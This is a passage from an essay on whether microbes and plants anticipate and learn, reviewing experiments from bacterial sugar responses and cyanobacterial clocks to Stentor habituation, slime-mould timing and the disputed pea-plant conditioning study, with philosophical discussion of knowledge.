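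In one of the failures, galactose turns the maltose genes *down*, even though galactose is plentiful early in the gut and maltose later. The researchers made random mutants and found some in which galactose turned the genes up, so the bacterium could evolve the expected response. These mutants were 12 to 20 per cent less fit than normal cells, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose. Rai and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* can anticipate a condition either positively or negatively, depending on what is appropriate. That makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because a response in either direction would then confirm it. It is more natural to say that the bacterium doesn't use galactose as a sign of maltose, because doing so would lower its fitness.

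Stronger evidence comes from experiments that create a new pairing. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) describes yeast repeatedly exposed to a harmless dose of caffeine, followed by a toxin. According to the Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017), the yeast began using caffeine as a warning in as few as 50 generations. Because the experimenters had invented the pairing, the yeast's earlier history could not explain this. But such links do not always evolve. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose followed by either heat or lactose, once a day for 113 days, and found no sign that the bacteria had connected them, though he acknowledged that his tests might have missed a weak effect.

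### The three-protein clock of cyanobacteria

A clock allows an organism to prepare for a regular event without waiting for a cue. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have the simplest clock that biologists understand well. It consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, and works roughly like this:

1. During the day, KaiA binds to KaiC and makes it attach phosphate groups to itself.
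2. Around dusk, KaiC is carrying so many phosphates that it changes shape and binds KaiB.
3. KaiB captures KaiA. Without KaiA's help, KaiC gradually loses its phosphates during the night.
4. Near dawn, KaiC releases KaiB, which lets go of KaiA, and the cycle starts again.

In 2005 Masato Nakajima, Takao Kondo and colleagues mixed the cyanobacterial clock proteins KaiA, KaiB and KaiC in a test tube with ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The number of phosphates attached to KaiC rose and fell about once a day for at least three days, without cells, genes or daylight. In a living cell, other proteins link this cycle to the activity of genes, and changes in the cell's energy supply at nightfall keep the clock synchronized with the sun.

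The clock lets cells prepare for changes in light. Some cyanobacteria both photosynthesise and take nitrogen from the air, but the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* explains that these cells photosynthesise by day and make more of the enzyme just before dark.

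In 1998 Yan Ouyang, Carl Johnson and colleagues tested whether the clock's timing matters. They used normal cells, whose clocks run at about 25 hours, and mutants with clocks of about 23 or 30 hours. All the strains grew about equally well separately. When two strains were mixed, the one whose clock was closer to the cycle of light and dark took over. The short-period mutant won when the cycle lasted 22 hours and the long-period mutant won when it lasted 30, so neither was simply a weaker cell. In 2004 Johnson's group found that cells whose clocks did not work lost to normal cells under alternating light and dark, but did at least as well in constant light, where there is no dawn to prepare for.

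These competitions show that a matching clock is useful, but not exactly why. It might help the cells prepare for dawn, or it might only keep conflicting processes from running at the same time. A mismatched clock might also harm cells by starting processes at the wrong time, though this would not explain why cells with no working clock lose too.

### Cyanobacteria that prepare for cold

In 2024 Luísa Jabbur, Benjamin Bratton and Carl Johnson reported that cyanobacteria can also prepare for a season. They kept cells at a constant warm temperature for about a week under short, medium or long days, then put them in ice-cold water. Cells from short days survived up to about three times as well as the others. These cells had changed the fats in their membranes in a way that helps membranes work in the cold.

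Short days also leave cells with less light and therefore less energy, which could explain their better survival, since slow-growing cells are often tougher. Tests on mutants without a working clock largely rule out this explanation. The mutants got just as little light, but short days did not improve their survival. The experiment therefore shows the first three signs of anticipation. Testing for the fourth would require growing cyanobacteria for many generations under conditions where short days come before heat.

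These bacteria can divide every five or six hours in good conditions, so a cell exposed to the cold may be several generations removed from the one exposed to the first short day. One short day was not enough to produce the effect, so dividing cells must pass on some record of the preceding days.

### Clocks, scents and defences in plants

Plants also benefit from a clock that matches the day. In 2005 Antony Dodd, Alex Webb and colleagues grew thale cress with normal, fast, slow or stopped clocks in light-dark cycles of different lengths. Plants whose clocks matched the cycle contained more chlorophyll, took in more carbon and grew larger. As in the cyanobacteria, mutants with fast clocks did better in short cycles and those with slow clocks in long ones.

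A clock can also help a plant defend itself. Cabbage looper caterpillars feed mostly by day, and in 2012 Danielle Goodspeed, Janet Braam and colleagues found that thale cress produces more jasmonates, the hormones that switch on its defences, at around the time the caterpillars feed most. They kept some plants on the same schedule of light and dark as the caterpillars and others on the opposite schedule, then put the caterpillars on the plants. The caterpillars did far more damage to the plants whose clocks were twelve hours out of step with their own. Sharing the caterpillars' schedule gave no such protection to mutants with faulty clocks or without jasmonates.

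Plants also respond to signs of damage in their neighbours, which biologists call eavesdropping. When Richard Karban and colleagues clipped sagebrush in California to imitate insect damage, wild tobacco plants next to it later lost fewer leaves to insects than those beside unclipped sagebrush. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked airflow between the plants, but not when they separated the roots. The tobacco was evidently responding to a harmless scent. Deans notes that such scents sometimes switch on a plant's defences directly and sometimes only prime them, so that the plant responds faster if an insect arrives.

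Pea plants can also close their pores in response to a neighbour's drought. In 2011 Omer Falik, Ariel Novoplansky and colleagues grew peas in a row, with each plant's roots divided between two pots so that it shared soil with the plant on either side. They put the first plant under drought stress. Within about 15 minutes its unstressed neighbour had closed its pores, and within an hour so had plants further along the row. This shows the first two signs of anticipation but not the third, since the researchers didn't measure whether closing early helped the plants.

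Short days alone can make young aspens stop growing and form winter buds, even in a warm growth chamber. In 2006 Henrik Böhlenius, Ove Nilsson and colleagues compared aspens from different latitudes and found that northern trees stop growing at much longer day lengths than southern ones, which fits the earlier northern winter. A northern aspen planted further south therefore stops growing too soon and misses part of the summer. Trees that stay where they are may also come to stop too soon, because the climate is warming while day lengths stay the same. In *Life in fluctuating environments*, Bernhardt, O’Connor and colleagues warn that human activity is making many of the cues that organisms use less reliable. On a reliabilist view, a tree could then lose knowledge because the climate had warmed, even if nothing inside the tree had changed.

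### Do plants anticipate at all?

Despite this evidence, some plant biologists appear to deny that plants anticipate anything. In *Debunking a myth* (2020), Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues argue against plant consciousness. They write that nobody has shown plants performing "the proactive, anticipatory behaviors associated with consciousness", and that plants only "sense and follow stimulus trails reactively".

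Single-celled amoebae don't need foresight to find their way through a maze to a source of attractive chemicals, although their behaviour looks like planning. The cells break the chemical down as they go. A dead end soon runs out of it, while the path to the source keeps supplying more, so a cell that always moves towards the higher concentration will usually take the right turning. The editorial *Intelligence without neurons* makes a similar point about plant roots, which can seem to search intelligently for phosphorus when each part of the root is only responding to conditions around it and competing with other parts for resources. This could also explain the behaviour of some of the pea roots that Lee and colleagues describe.

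This explanation cannot account for the aspen's response, because the tree has no trail to follow. Shorter days are a different stimulus from frost, and the tree responds to them even in a warm room. Mallatt and colleagues could accept this, because their claim is about the kind of anticipation that indicates consciousness.

In *Many Paths to Anticipatory Behavior*, Sims (2022) uses "anticipation" much more broadly. He counts an organism as anticipating if it coordinates its behaviour with a future state and so influences how, or whether, that state comes about. He also counts making a gene product as behaviour. By this definition the aspen anticipates winter and *E. coli* anticipates maltose, whether or not either has any experience. Sims follows Rosen in assuming that anticipation requires an internal model, but the experiments don't test that assumption.

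So the dispute is partly about words. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, complain that their opponents redefine accepted cognitive terms. They are partly right, but the accepted meaning of anticipation is less settled than they suggest. Lyon gives two definitions. In the broad one, an organism changes its behaviour on the basis that if one thing is happening, another should follow. The narrow, human one requires an expectation that comes from past experience and that the individual could make explicit. Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, say that plants anticipate but deny that plants feel anything, which is consistent if they are using the broad definition.

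There is also a factual question about how flexible the responses are. The philosopher Fred Adams has argued that plants and bacteria have no cognition because they respond only to present conditions, and in a fixed way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plant behaviour resembles animal behaviour in many ways. The aspen's response serves a later condition, so it is not just a response to present ones. But it could still be fixed, and if it is, the tree's state is not much like a belief.

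### What the lineage learned and what the individual learned

Experimenters often describe these results as learning. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Bacteria can plan ahead* (2009) quotes Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the work on sugars and stresses, as saying "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning". The comparison with Pavlov is useful, but no single bacterium learned what lactose means in the way that Pavlov's dog learned, during its own life, what the bell meant. The same is true of Popper's apple tree and winter.

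Each organism does find out for itself that the cue is present, just as Popper's goose inherited its eyes but had to see the fox.

| Result | What the lineage supplied | What the individual's own life supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and low oxygen in *E. coli* | The link between them | It is warm now |
| Lactose and maltose in *E. coli* | The link and its direction | There is lactose here |
| Heat and oxidative stress in yeast | The link and its direction | It is hot now |
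| Caffeine and toxin in yeast | The link, within about 50 generations | There is caffeine here |
| Clocks in cyanobacteria and plants | A cycle of about a day, and what to do at each stage | The local time of dawn and dusk |
| Short days and cold in cyanobacteria | The link between them | Recent short days, some of which only the cell's ancestors met |
| Scents and insects in wild tobacco | Probably the link between them | A neighbour is giving off the scent |

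The clocks come closest to individual learning. Each plant inherits the length of the cycle but sets its clock by the dawns it has been exposed to, and it will reset the clock if moved to another time zone. The plants in Goodspeed's experiment defended themselves at the wrong hour because of their own past rather than their ancestors'. But a plant can adjust only the timing. If caterpillars began to feed at midnight, a plant on a normal light schedule would keep raising its defences by day, even after many nights of damage.

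Sims describes four ways an organism could acquire the ability to anticipate: genetic mutation, inherited chemical marks on its genes, associative learning and the Baldwin effect. Only associative learning happens entirely within one life, and he sees no good evidence of it in bacteria, yeast or slime moulds. In *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure of a changing environment* (2021), Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov use a mathematical model to show that a small change to a common way of regulating metabolism could, in principle, let a cell learn how its surroundings fluctuate without having to evolve. Experiments can test whether real cells do this by exposing an individual to a pattern its ancestors never met. In one such experiment, a slime mould slowed down when the next in a series of shocks was due.

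## Experiments on learning in single cells, slime moulds and plants

No slime mould evolved in a place where the air turned cold and dry for ten minutes exactly once an hour, so if one comes to slow down on that schedule, it must have acquired the schedule from its own recent experience. Such learning is the strongest reply to the charge by Adams and others that plants and microbes only run inherited programmes. It would also meet Dretske's demand that the individual itself must have learned, and it would show improvement with experience, the mark of know-how that nobody had tested in pea roots.

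Researchers have mostly looked for two forms of learning, habituation and associative learning. Habituation is a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus, as when someone who has moved next to a railway stops noticing the trains. Associative learning is learning that one event goes with another, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell went with food. Associative learning matters more for knowledge-that, because an organism that has learned that A goes with B seems to be in a state about B when only A is present, whereas an organism can habituate without being in such a state.

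### Ruling out fatigue, numbness and injury

A change in behaviour can look like learning but have a more ordinary cause. The first three explanations in the table below are alternatives to habituation, and the last three are alternatives to associative learning (also called conditioning).

| Rival explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue: the organism can no longer make the response | Try a different stimulus of similar strength, which a tired organism would also ignore |
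| Sensory adaptation: the receptors stop registering the stimulus for a while | Wait, since adaptation usually wears off much sooner than habituation |
| Injury | Let the organism rest and see whether the response comes back |
| Sensitisation: a strong stimulus makes the organism respond more to everything | Give other individuals the same stimuli, but not paired |
| The cue has an effect of its own | Give the cue to untrained individuals |
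| Food or chemicals from the training are still around | Test the organism in clean surroundings |

### Stentor

*Stentor* is a genus of trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organisms. In a 1906 book, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described repeatedly releasing grains of red dye onto one species, *Stentor roeselii*. The cell first bent away. When the grains kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia, which pushed the water away from its mouth. Then it contracted into its tube, and after doing this many times it detached and swam away. Once it had started contracting, it contracted as soon as new grains arrived, without bending first. Jennings concluded that something inside the cell had changed. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since a tired cell would hardly move on to more strenuous responses.

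A team tried and failed to repeat Jennings's result in 1967, and experts largely stopped believing him. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 1967 team had used the wrong species, *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Scientific American, that species strongly prefers to swim, whereas Jennings's prefers to stay put. In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena filmed the right species and confirmed the sequence. They also found that whether a cell contracts or detaches resembles a fair coin toss.

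Jennings's observations were sound, but they are poor evidence of learning. An alarm clock built to beep louder every minute also responds differently to the same situation, and the cell's sequence may similarly be built in, through inheritance. The coin toss makes the behaviour less predictable but no more learned. According to SciTechDaily, Dexter's team regards the behaviour as a sequence of decisions, distinct from both habituation and conditioning.

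*S. coeruleus*, the species that gave the 1967 team disappointing results, has turned out to be an excellent subject for studying habituation. When its dish is tapped, it contracts into a ball. After repeated taps it stops contracting, but it still contracts when the tap is stronger, so it isn't simply worn out. In the early 1970s the American researcher David Wood found that cells that had stopped responding to taps still responded to light. Their insensitivity to taps could last for hours.

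Rajan and Makushok (2023) found that each cell switches from responding to not responding in a single step, rather than becoming a little less likely to contract with each tap. The response of a whole dish of cells fades gradually because different cells switch at different times. Thale cress registers winter in a similar way, one cell at a time.

Animals that have habituated once usually do so faster the next time, and *Stentor* appears to do the same. But a cell might only seem to habituate faster because it had not fully recovered from the first round of taps and so had less far to go in the second. One reviewer of *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* had long suspected this, and the paper addresses the problem with an analysis designed to detect faster habituation even when recovery is incomplete.

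The most recent work is on the mechanism. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found that cells habituated faster and stayed habituated longer when drugs stopped them from making new proteins. *Stentor* seems to need new proteins to forget. The results fit a model in which repeated taps inactivate touch receptors on the cell's surface through calcium signals and the attachment of phosphate.

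The receptor in that model stops working, which sounds like sensory adaptation, and habituation is supposed to exclude that. The distinction is fairly clear in animals, because adaptation happens in the sense organ and habituation happens deeper in the nervous system. A single cell has much less separation between sensing and later processing. There are still good reasons to call the change in *Stentor* habituation, since it lasts for hours and develops faster the second time. But these results show that it behaves like habituation in animals, and the mechanism may be much simpler.

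The mechanism behind habituation may be very simple. Harvard Medical School's *How cells habituate* reports computer models in which four small molecular networks show the hallmarks of habituation. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) gave human kidney cells a light-sensitive protein and flashed light at them. The cells' electrical response declined with repetition, recovered after a rest, and depended on how strong and frequent the flashes were. Few people would say that a kidney cell knows anything about flashes, so habituation alone cannot be enough for knowledge.

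### Can a single cell be conditioned?

The American psychologist Beatrice Gelber thought that single cells could learn. In experiments she published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of *Paramecium*, a ciliate that eats bacteria, and coated the wire with bacteria before every third dip. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such change, nor did untrained cells. Gelber later found that the effect could last up to 12 hours, long enough for a *Paramecium* to divide several times.

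Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed in the water, so the cells were gathering at food. Gelber replied that she stirred the water between trials, but Jensen said she had not stirred it enough. Two other researchers then repeated her experiment and got her result, but it disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously after the last training trial. That seems to favour Jensen, but they did not check how vigorous stirring affects a *Paramecium*. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze just after being shaken hard.

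Gershman and colleagues also defend Gelber by arguing that stirring spreads the bacteria everywhere, so the wire stops being a sign of food. They note that animals, too, stop responding to a signal when food is just as common without it. This defence is a little strained, because animals usually need repeated experience of the new arrangement, whereas a single stir was enough here. Gelber's better evidence is that her cells did not approach the wire in the dark, although leftover bacteria ought to attract them with or without light.

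Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the food problem by giving single cells a vibration followed by an electric shock. A shock makes a *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin. The vibration alone did not do this at first, but after repeated pairings the cells increasingly jerked during the vibration, before the shock. Cells given the same number of vibrations and shocks, but never together, showed no lasting increase. This control is needed to rule out sensitisation, and it makes the experiment the best evidence of conditioning in *Paramecium*. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, and the idea that single cells learn "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists, as Gershman says in The Scientist's *Can single cells learn*.

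Earlier experiments also give reason for caution. Several researchers found that *Paramecium* cells got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down it, and took this for learning. In 1994 D. J. Hinkle and Wood tried the same with *Stentor*. Their cells swam downwards more and more often even when the way out was at the top.

In 2019 Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues reported conditioning in *Amoeba proteus*, an amoeba that normally crawls towards the negative pole in an electric field. They put a peptide that attracts amoebae at the positive pole. Afterwards, with the field alone, many of the cells crawled towards the positive pole and continued to do so for 44 minutes on average. *Plant intelligence dux* (Trewavas 2024), a defence of plant intelligence, cites the result as learning by association of the kind Pavlov found in dogs. But the electric field already affected how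 the amoebae moved before the experiment, unlike Pavlov's bell, which initially meant nothing to the dogs. The researchers also presented the field and the peptide together, so the experiment does not show that the amoebae treated one as a sign that the other was coming. The treatment may just have reversed their response to electricity.

Gershman's group has since studied *Stentor*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave the cells a weak tap and, one second later, a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap. This response then faded, although the strong taps continued.

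Conditioning would produce this rise, whereas habituation to the weak tap would produce a decline. The fading is harder to interpret, because if a cell had learned that a weak tap means a strong one is coming, the weak tap was as good a warning on the fortieth trial as on the tenth. Perhaps the cells were also habituating to the strong taps, so the warning mattered less and less.

### Slime moulds that kept time

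The slime mould in these experiments is *Physarum polycephalum*, the yellow species that most laboratories use. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it creep along a narrow lane in warm, moist air. Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and each time the slime mould slowed down. They then kept the air warm and moist, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down when a fourth pulse would have come, and some did so again one interval later. The researchers saw this effect with several intervals between about half an hour and an hour and a half. After the slowing had stopped, a single new pulse could bring it back at the old interval.

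The response to a single reminder is the most impressive part, because the slime mould had apparently kept the interval while showing no sign of it. But Saigusa and colleagues had a fairly simple explanation, which is that the cell contains many chemical processes that rise and fall at different rates. Regular pulses bring those with a matching rhythm into step, and they stay in step for a while after the pulses stop. Similarly, if someone sings a note into an open piano with the pedal down, the string with the same pitch goes on sounding after the singing stops. This kind of persistence doesn't require the cell to expect another pulse.

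One difference is that the slime mould's rhythm changes its behaviour in a way that would have suited the next pulse if it had come. Although the range of intervals it can pick up is presumably inherited, the particular interval is not. This is therefore a counterexample to the claim that such organisms only run inherited programmes, even if the individual adds only the length of one interval. The finding still rests largely on one group's experiments.

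### Slime moulds that got used to bitterness

Habituation in *Physarum* is better established. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that repel slime moulds but were harmless at the doses used. The slime moulds crossed these bridges slowly at first, but became much less reluctant over five days of daily crossings. After two days without the substance they were reluctant again, so injury is unlikely to explain the change.

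Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, argues that this rules out fatigue and general sensory adaptation. It does not rule out a loss of sensitivity to quinine alone, which would give the same result.

Slime moulds can also pass the effect on to each other when they touch and fuse into one. Vogel and Dussutour accustomed about 2,000 slime moulds to salt, which also repels them, and kept about as many that had never been exposed to it. If a naive slime mould fused with an accustomed one for three hours before the experimenters separated them, the naive one then crossed salt as readily as its partner. One hour was not enough, because the two needed time to grow a vein between them, so something seems to have flowed through the vein.

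Salt itself may carry the habituation. In 2019 Aurèle Boussard, Dussutour and colleagues found that slime moulds take up sodium as they get used to it, and keep both the sodium and the habituation through a month of dormancy. When the researchers made untrained slime moulds absorb sodium for two hours, the moulds behaved as if they had been trained.

This is excellent evidence for a memory trace, because the researchers put the trace in and the behaviour followed. It is less clearly evidence of learning. A cell full of salt may cross salty jelly readily because the jelly is no longer so different from the cell's own contents. Boussard and colleagues call the sodium a "circulating memory", which is fair if memory only has to be a trace that the organism uses. But this trace is a sample of the substance that the slime mould has got used to, and the explanation would not extend to a physical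 stimulus such as a tap, which leaves no sample behind.

### Mimosa

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when something touches or shakes it. The French botanist René Desfontaines is supposed to have had potted mimosas driven around Paris in a carriage. They folded their leaves when the ride began and opened them again while the carriage was still rattling over the cobbles. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains why reopening would be useful. A folded leaf catches less light, so a plant that stayed shut throughout a rainstorm would lose energy needlessly.

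In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues tested this by dropping potted plants 15 centimetres onto foam 60 times, a few seconds apart. Some of the 56 plants began to reopen their leaves after just a few drops, and by the end of the training the leaves stayed open. Segundo Ortin (2025), in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition*, notes that the effect lasted up to 28 days in some plants, and that plants in dim light, which have more to lose by closing, learned sooner and remembered longer.

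A plant that has folded its leaves dozens of times might stop because it is exhausted. To check, the researchers shook plants that had stopped responding to the drop, and the plants folded their leaves again. In 2018 the psychologist Robert Biegler replied that the evidence for habituation was still insufficient. The check is weak because shaking may be a stronger stimulus than a short fall, and a tired plant may still respond to a stronger stimulus. The experiment needed a second stimulus that untrained plants respond to exactly as strongly as they do to the drop.

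The effect's persistence for 28 days is better evidence against fatigue, since a plant should recover from 60 drops much sooner. However, the drops could have caused a slower physical change, such as stiffening the joints at the base of the leaves, much as wind thickens a tree's trunk. That explanation would be less plausible if the same plants folded normally when shaken on day 28.

### Peas in a Y-shaped pipe

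The most famous claim about plant learning comes from Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of its own Y-shaped pipe. Either arm of the pipe could hold a small fan and a blue light. The fan blew for 90 minutes, three times a day for three days. The light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. It was always in the same arm as the fan for some plants and in the opposite arm for the others. The researchers kept swapping the arms, so only the fan reliably indicated where the light would appear.

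By the fourth day the shoots were about a centimetre below the fork and would soon have to grow into one arm or the other. The researchers left 19 plants undisturbed in the dark and gave the other 26 the fan without the light. Peas grow towards blue light, so a plant that had learned nothing might grow into the arm where it had last been lit. The researchers therefore always placed the fan so that, going by the training, light would come from the other arm.

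| Training | Where the fan blew in the test | Where learning would lead | Plants that grew there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in the fan's arm | In the arm without the last light | Towards the fan | 8 of 13 |
| Light opposite the fan | In the arm with the last light | Away from the fan | 9 of 13 |
| Either (undisturbed plants) | No fan | – | 0 of 19 grew away from the last light |

Using two kinds of training guarded against mistaking a fixed response to moving air for learning. If peas simply grew towards moving air, the plants in the second row would have grown the wrong way, and if they simply grew away from it, those in the first row would have.

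However, 17 plants out of 26 is weak evidence on its own, since 26 coin tosses give at least 17 heads about 8 per cent of the time. The result is impressive only in comparison with the 19 undisturbed plants, which all went the other way. It therefore matters whether the fan could have caused that difference without any learning. In both rows, learning leads the plant away from the last light. But a fan blowing on the shoot might simply weaken the pull of that light, which would also send about half the plants away from it.

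An earlier test does not rule this out. Gagliano and colleagues gave 30 seedlings light from both arms and a fan in one, and the fan made no significant difference to where they grew. This shows that peas neither seek nor avoid moving air, but with light from both arms, the test could not show whether a fan disrupts growth towards the last light. The study lacked a control group for which the fan and the light had moved independently before the test. If those plants had also scattered, the fan was only a disturbance. If they had all grown towards the last light, the case for learning would have been strong.

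A second experiment gives some reason to doubt that the fan just disturbs the plants. Among seedlings trained during their own daytime, 11 of 18 followed the fan, much as before. Among those trained during their own night, only 3 of 15 did. The other 12 grew towards the last light even though a fan was blowing, so the fan had not disrupted their response to the light.

### The failed replication

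Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with about four times as many plants in the main comparisons. After Markel removed the fans and lights, an observer with no other part in the work scored the plants in random order. Plants with a fan did not differ significantly from undisturbed plants after either kind of training. Differences as large as those observed would occur by chance at least a third of the time.

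Markel also ran controls for "fan-induced amnesia", training some plants with only the moving light and then exposing them to a fan for the first time in the test. The fan had no significant effect on them. But this couldn't settle whether a fan makes plants lose track of the last light, because Markel's plants hardly followed it even without a fan.

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied mainly that conditioning needs a stimulus that reliably produces a response, as food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Light had not done so in Markel's experiment, so pairing it with the fan could not condition the plants. They suspected that Markel had put the plants too close together and that light had leaked from one pipe to another.

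In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel asks instead why every undisturbed plant in the original study should have followed the last light. That light had shone for only an hour, after other sessions with light from the opposite side. Thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour of light. The light in the pipes also came largely from above, and pea shoots swing around in circles as they grow. From pictures of the two set-ups, Markel concludes that the replication did have more background light, but that nearly all the light reaching each plant came from its own pipe.

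An experiment in which the light barely works is a weak test of whether plants can learn about light, and Markel told the journal's reviewers that it should have included a light that stayed in one place. But the replication undermines the comparison that made the original result look strong. Chance is unlikely to explain that original comparison. Counting the daytime plants in the second experiment, all 29 undisturbed plants followed the last light. If two-thirds of peas normally do so, that would happen about once in 130,000 experiments, so something must have differed between the two laboratories.

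Several differences between the experiments could explain why Markel's results differed from the original ones. Markel could not get the original variety of pea and used another. Markel's fans had twice the rated speed of the original ones. Markel excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. Cvrčková, in *Associative learning in plants*, suggests that the lamps may explain the difference, since the original seedlings were first grown under white fluorescent light and Markel's under a mixture of red and blue. Cvrčková adds that if peas learn only under one sort of lamp, the ability may not matter much to them.

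FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Markel's as the only replication attempt. A group at the University of Murcia in Spain has been working on another. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* reports that the group ran into 11 problems, from germinating the seeds to building the apparatus. One is that the pipe is opaque, so neither study recorded when or how the shoots turned. The group plans to use the original seeds, film the plants throughout and publish its methods and predictions in advance. Segundo Ortin, writing in 2025 while this work was under way, thinks the evidence neither confirms nor refutes associative learning in plants.

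Other evidence that plants can learn by association is limited. Most earlier attempts to show it date from the 1960s, and a 2018 review that Mallatt and colleagues cite found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought together, and later to just one of them. They report that in three of the four genes they tested, one stimulus came to have the effect of the other. However, they paired the stimuli only once, used three plants for each measurement, and measured gene activity rather than the plants' behaviour.

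Trewavas suspects that reports of associative learning in plants are few because people who try to publish them meet "unwarranted negative attacks". Such attacks may discourage some researchers, but they do not explain why a larger repeat of the best-known experiment found no evidence of such learning.

### From habituation to association

This table ranks the claims from the best supported to the worst, with the experiment that would do most to help each one.

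| Claim | Strength of evidence | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* habituates to taps | Strong | Taps that regularly come before harm |
| Slime moulds habituate to bitter or salty substances | Good | A stimulus that the cell cannot absorb |
| *Mimosa* habituates to falls | Moderate | A second stimulus of matched strength |
| Slime moulds pick up the timing of pulses | Moderate | Repeats by other groups |
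| *Paramecium* associates vibration with shock | Moderate to weak | A modern repeat of the 1979 experiment |
| *Stentor* associates weak taps with strong ones | Weak so far | Repeats by other groups, with the order of the taps reversed |
| Amoebae associate an electric field with a peptide | Weak | A cue that untrained amoebae ignore |
| Tomatoes associate ultrasound with drought | Weak | A change in what the whole plant does |
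| Peas associate a fan with light | Weak, after a failed replication | Plants for which the fan and light are unrelated |

The order of the last few is debatable, and a claim ranked low may still be true. Conditioning can be hard to demonstrate even in animals with brains. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) reports failed attempts to repeat both classic and recent experiments on flatworms, which textbooks have long treated as capable of conditioning.

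The evidence is strongest for habituation, the form of learning that least supports attributing knowledge. A *Stentor* that ignores repeated taps need not have learned that they are harmless. It may merely respond less to whatever happens often, in which case it would go on ignoring the taps even if each one came just before an attack. If habituated cells started contracting again once taps regularly came before attacks, and other cells that met just as many attacks at unrelated times did not, there would be much better reason to think that their state had been about harm.

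## The objection that the concept of knowledge is stretched too far

If someone ran that experiment on *Stentor* and the cells started contracting again, a sceptic could accept the result and still refuse to say that the cells knew the taps had become dangerous. The sceptic would be objecting to the word "know", and the objection could take four forms. Biologists may have given the word a new meaning, so that they are no longer talking about knowledge. If the word applies to single cells, it may apply to thermostats too. Biologists may already have a better word. Or they may be speaking metaphorically, in which case the sceptic has no claim to deny.

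### Has the subject changed?

Fred Adams made the first complaint in 2018. He thinks that plants and bacteria respond only to the here and now, and in a fixed way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo set out his argument and reply to it in *Are plants cognitive?* Adams compares a plant with a garage door that stops closing when its sensor detects something in the way. Some plants fold their leaves when the temperature drops and open them when it rises, but Adams says that, like the door, "the plant thinks not, cognizes not". He thinks cognition also requires beliefs and concepts, which he describes as the kind of representation "associated with genuine knowledge". On this view, a scientist who says that a plant learns or chooses must be using those verbs in a new sense.

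Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that plants are much more flexible than garage doors. In 2008 Li and Zhang grew thale cress seedlings in a bottle with ordinary jelly on top and salty jelly below. The roots grew down, then curved back up before touching the salty layer. In 2017 Gruntman and colleagues simulated three kinds of neighbour for creeping cinquefoil, a plant that spreads by runners. Among short, dense neighbours, the plants grew upright. Among tall, dense ones, which they could neither outgrow nor get around, they produced the largest leaf area, which helps in shade. Among tall, sparse ones, they put out longer runners, which could reach the light between the neighbours.

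Segundo-Ortin and Calvo acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The root in the bottle might follow a rule as simple as "grow down unless there is too much salt", and a garage door with two sensors could follow a similar rule. Responding to a combination of cues is also weak evidence of cognition. A car's seat-belt alarm sounds only when someone is in the seat and the belt is undone, and nobody credits the alarm with cognition.

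But Adams is wrong that plants respond only to the here and now. *Lavatera cretica*, a relative of the hollyhock, turns its leaves at night toward where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for several days if it cannot track the sun. Some single cells also change with experience, as *Stentor* does when it habituates, so inheritance does not fix all of these responses.

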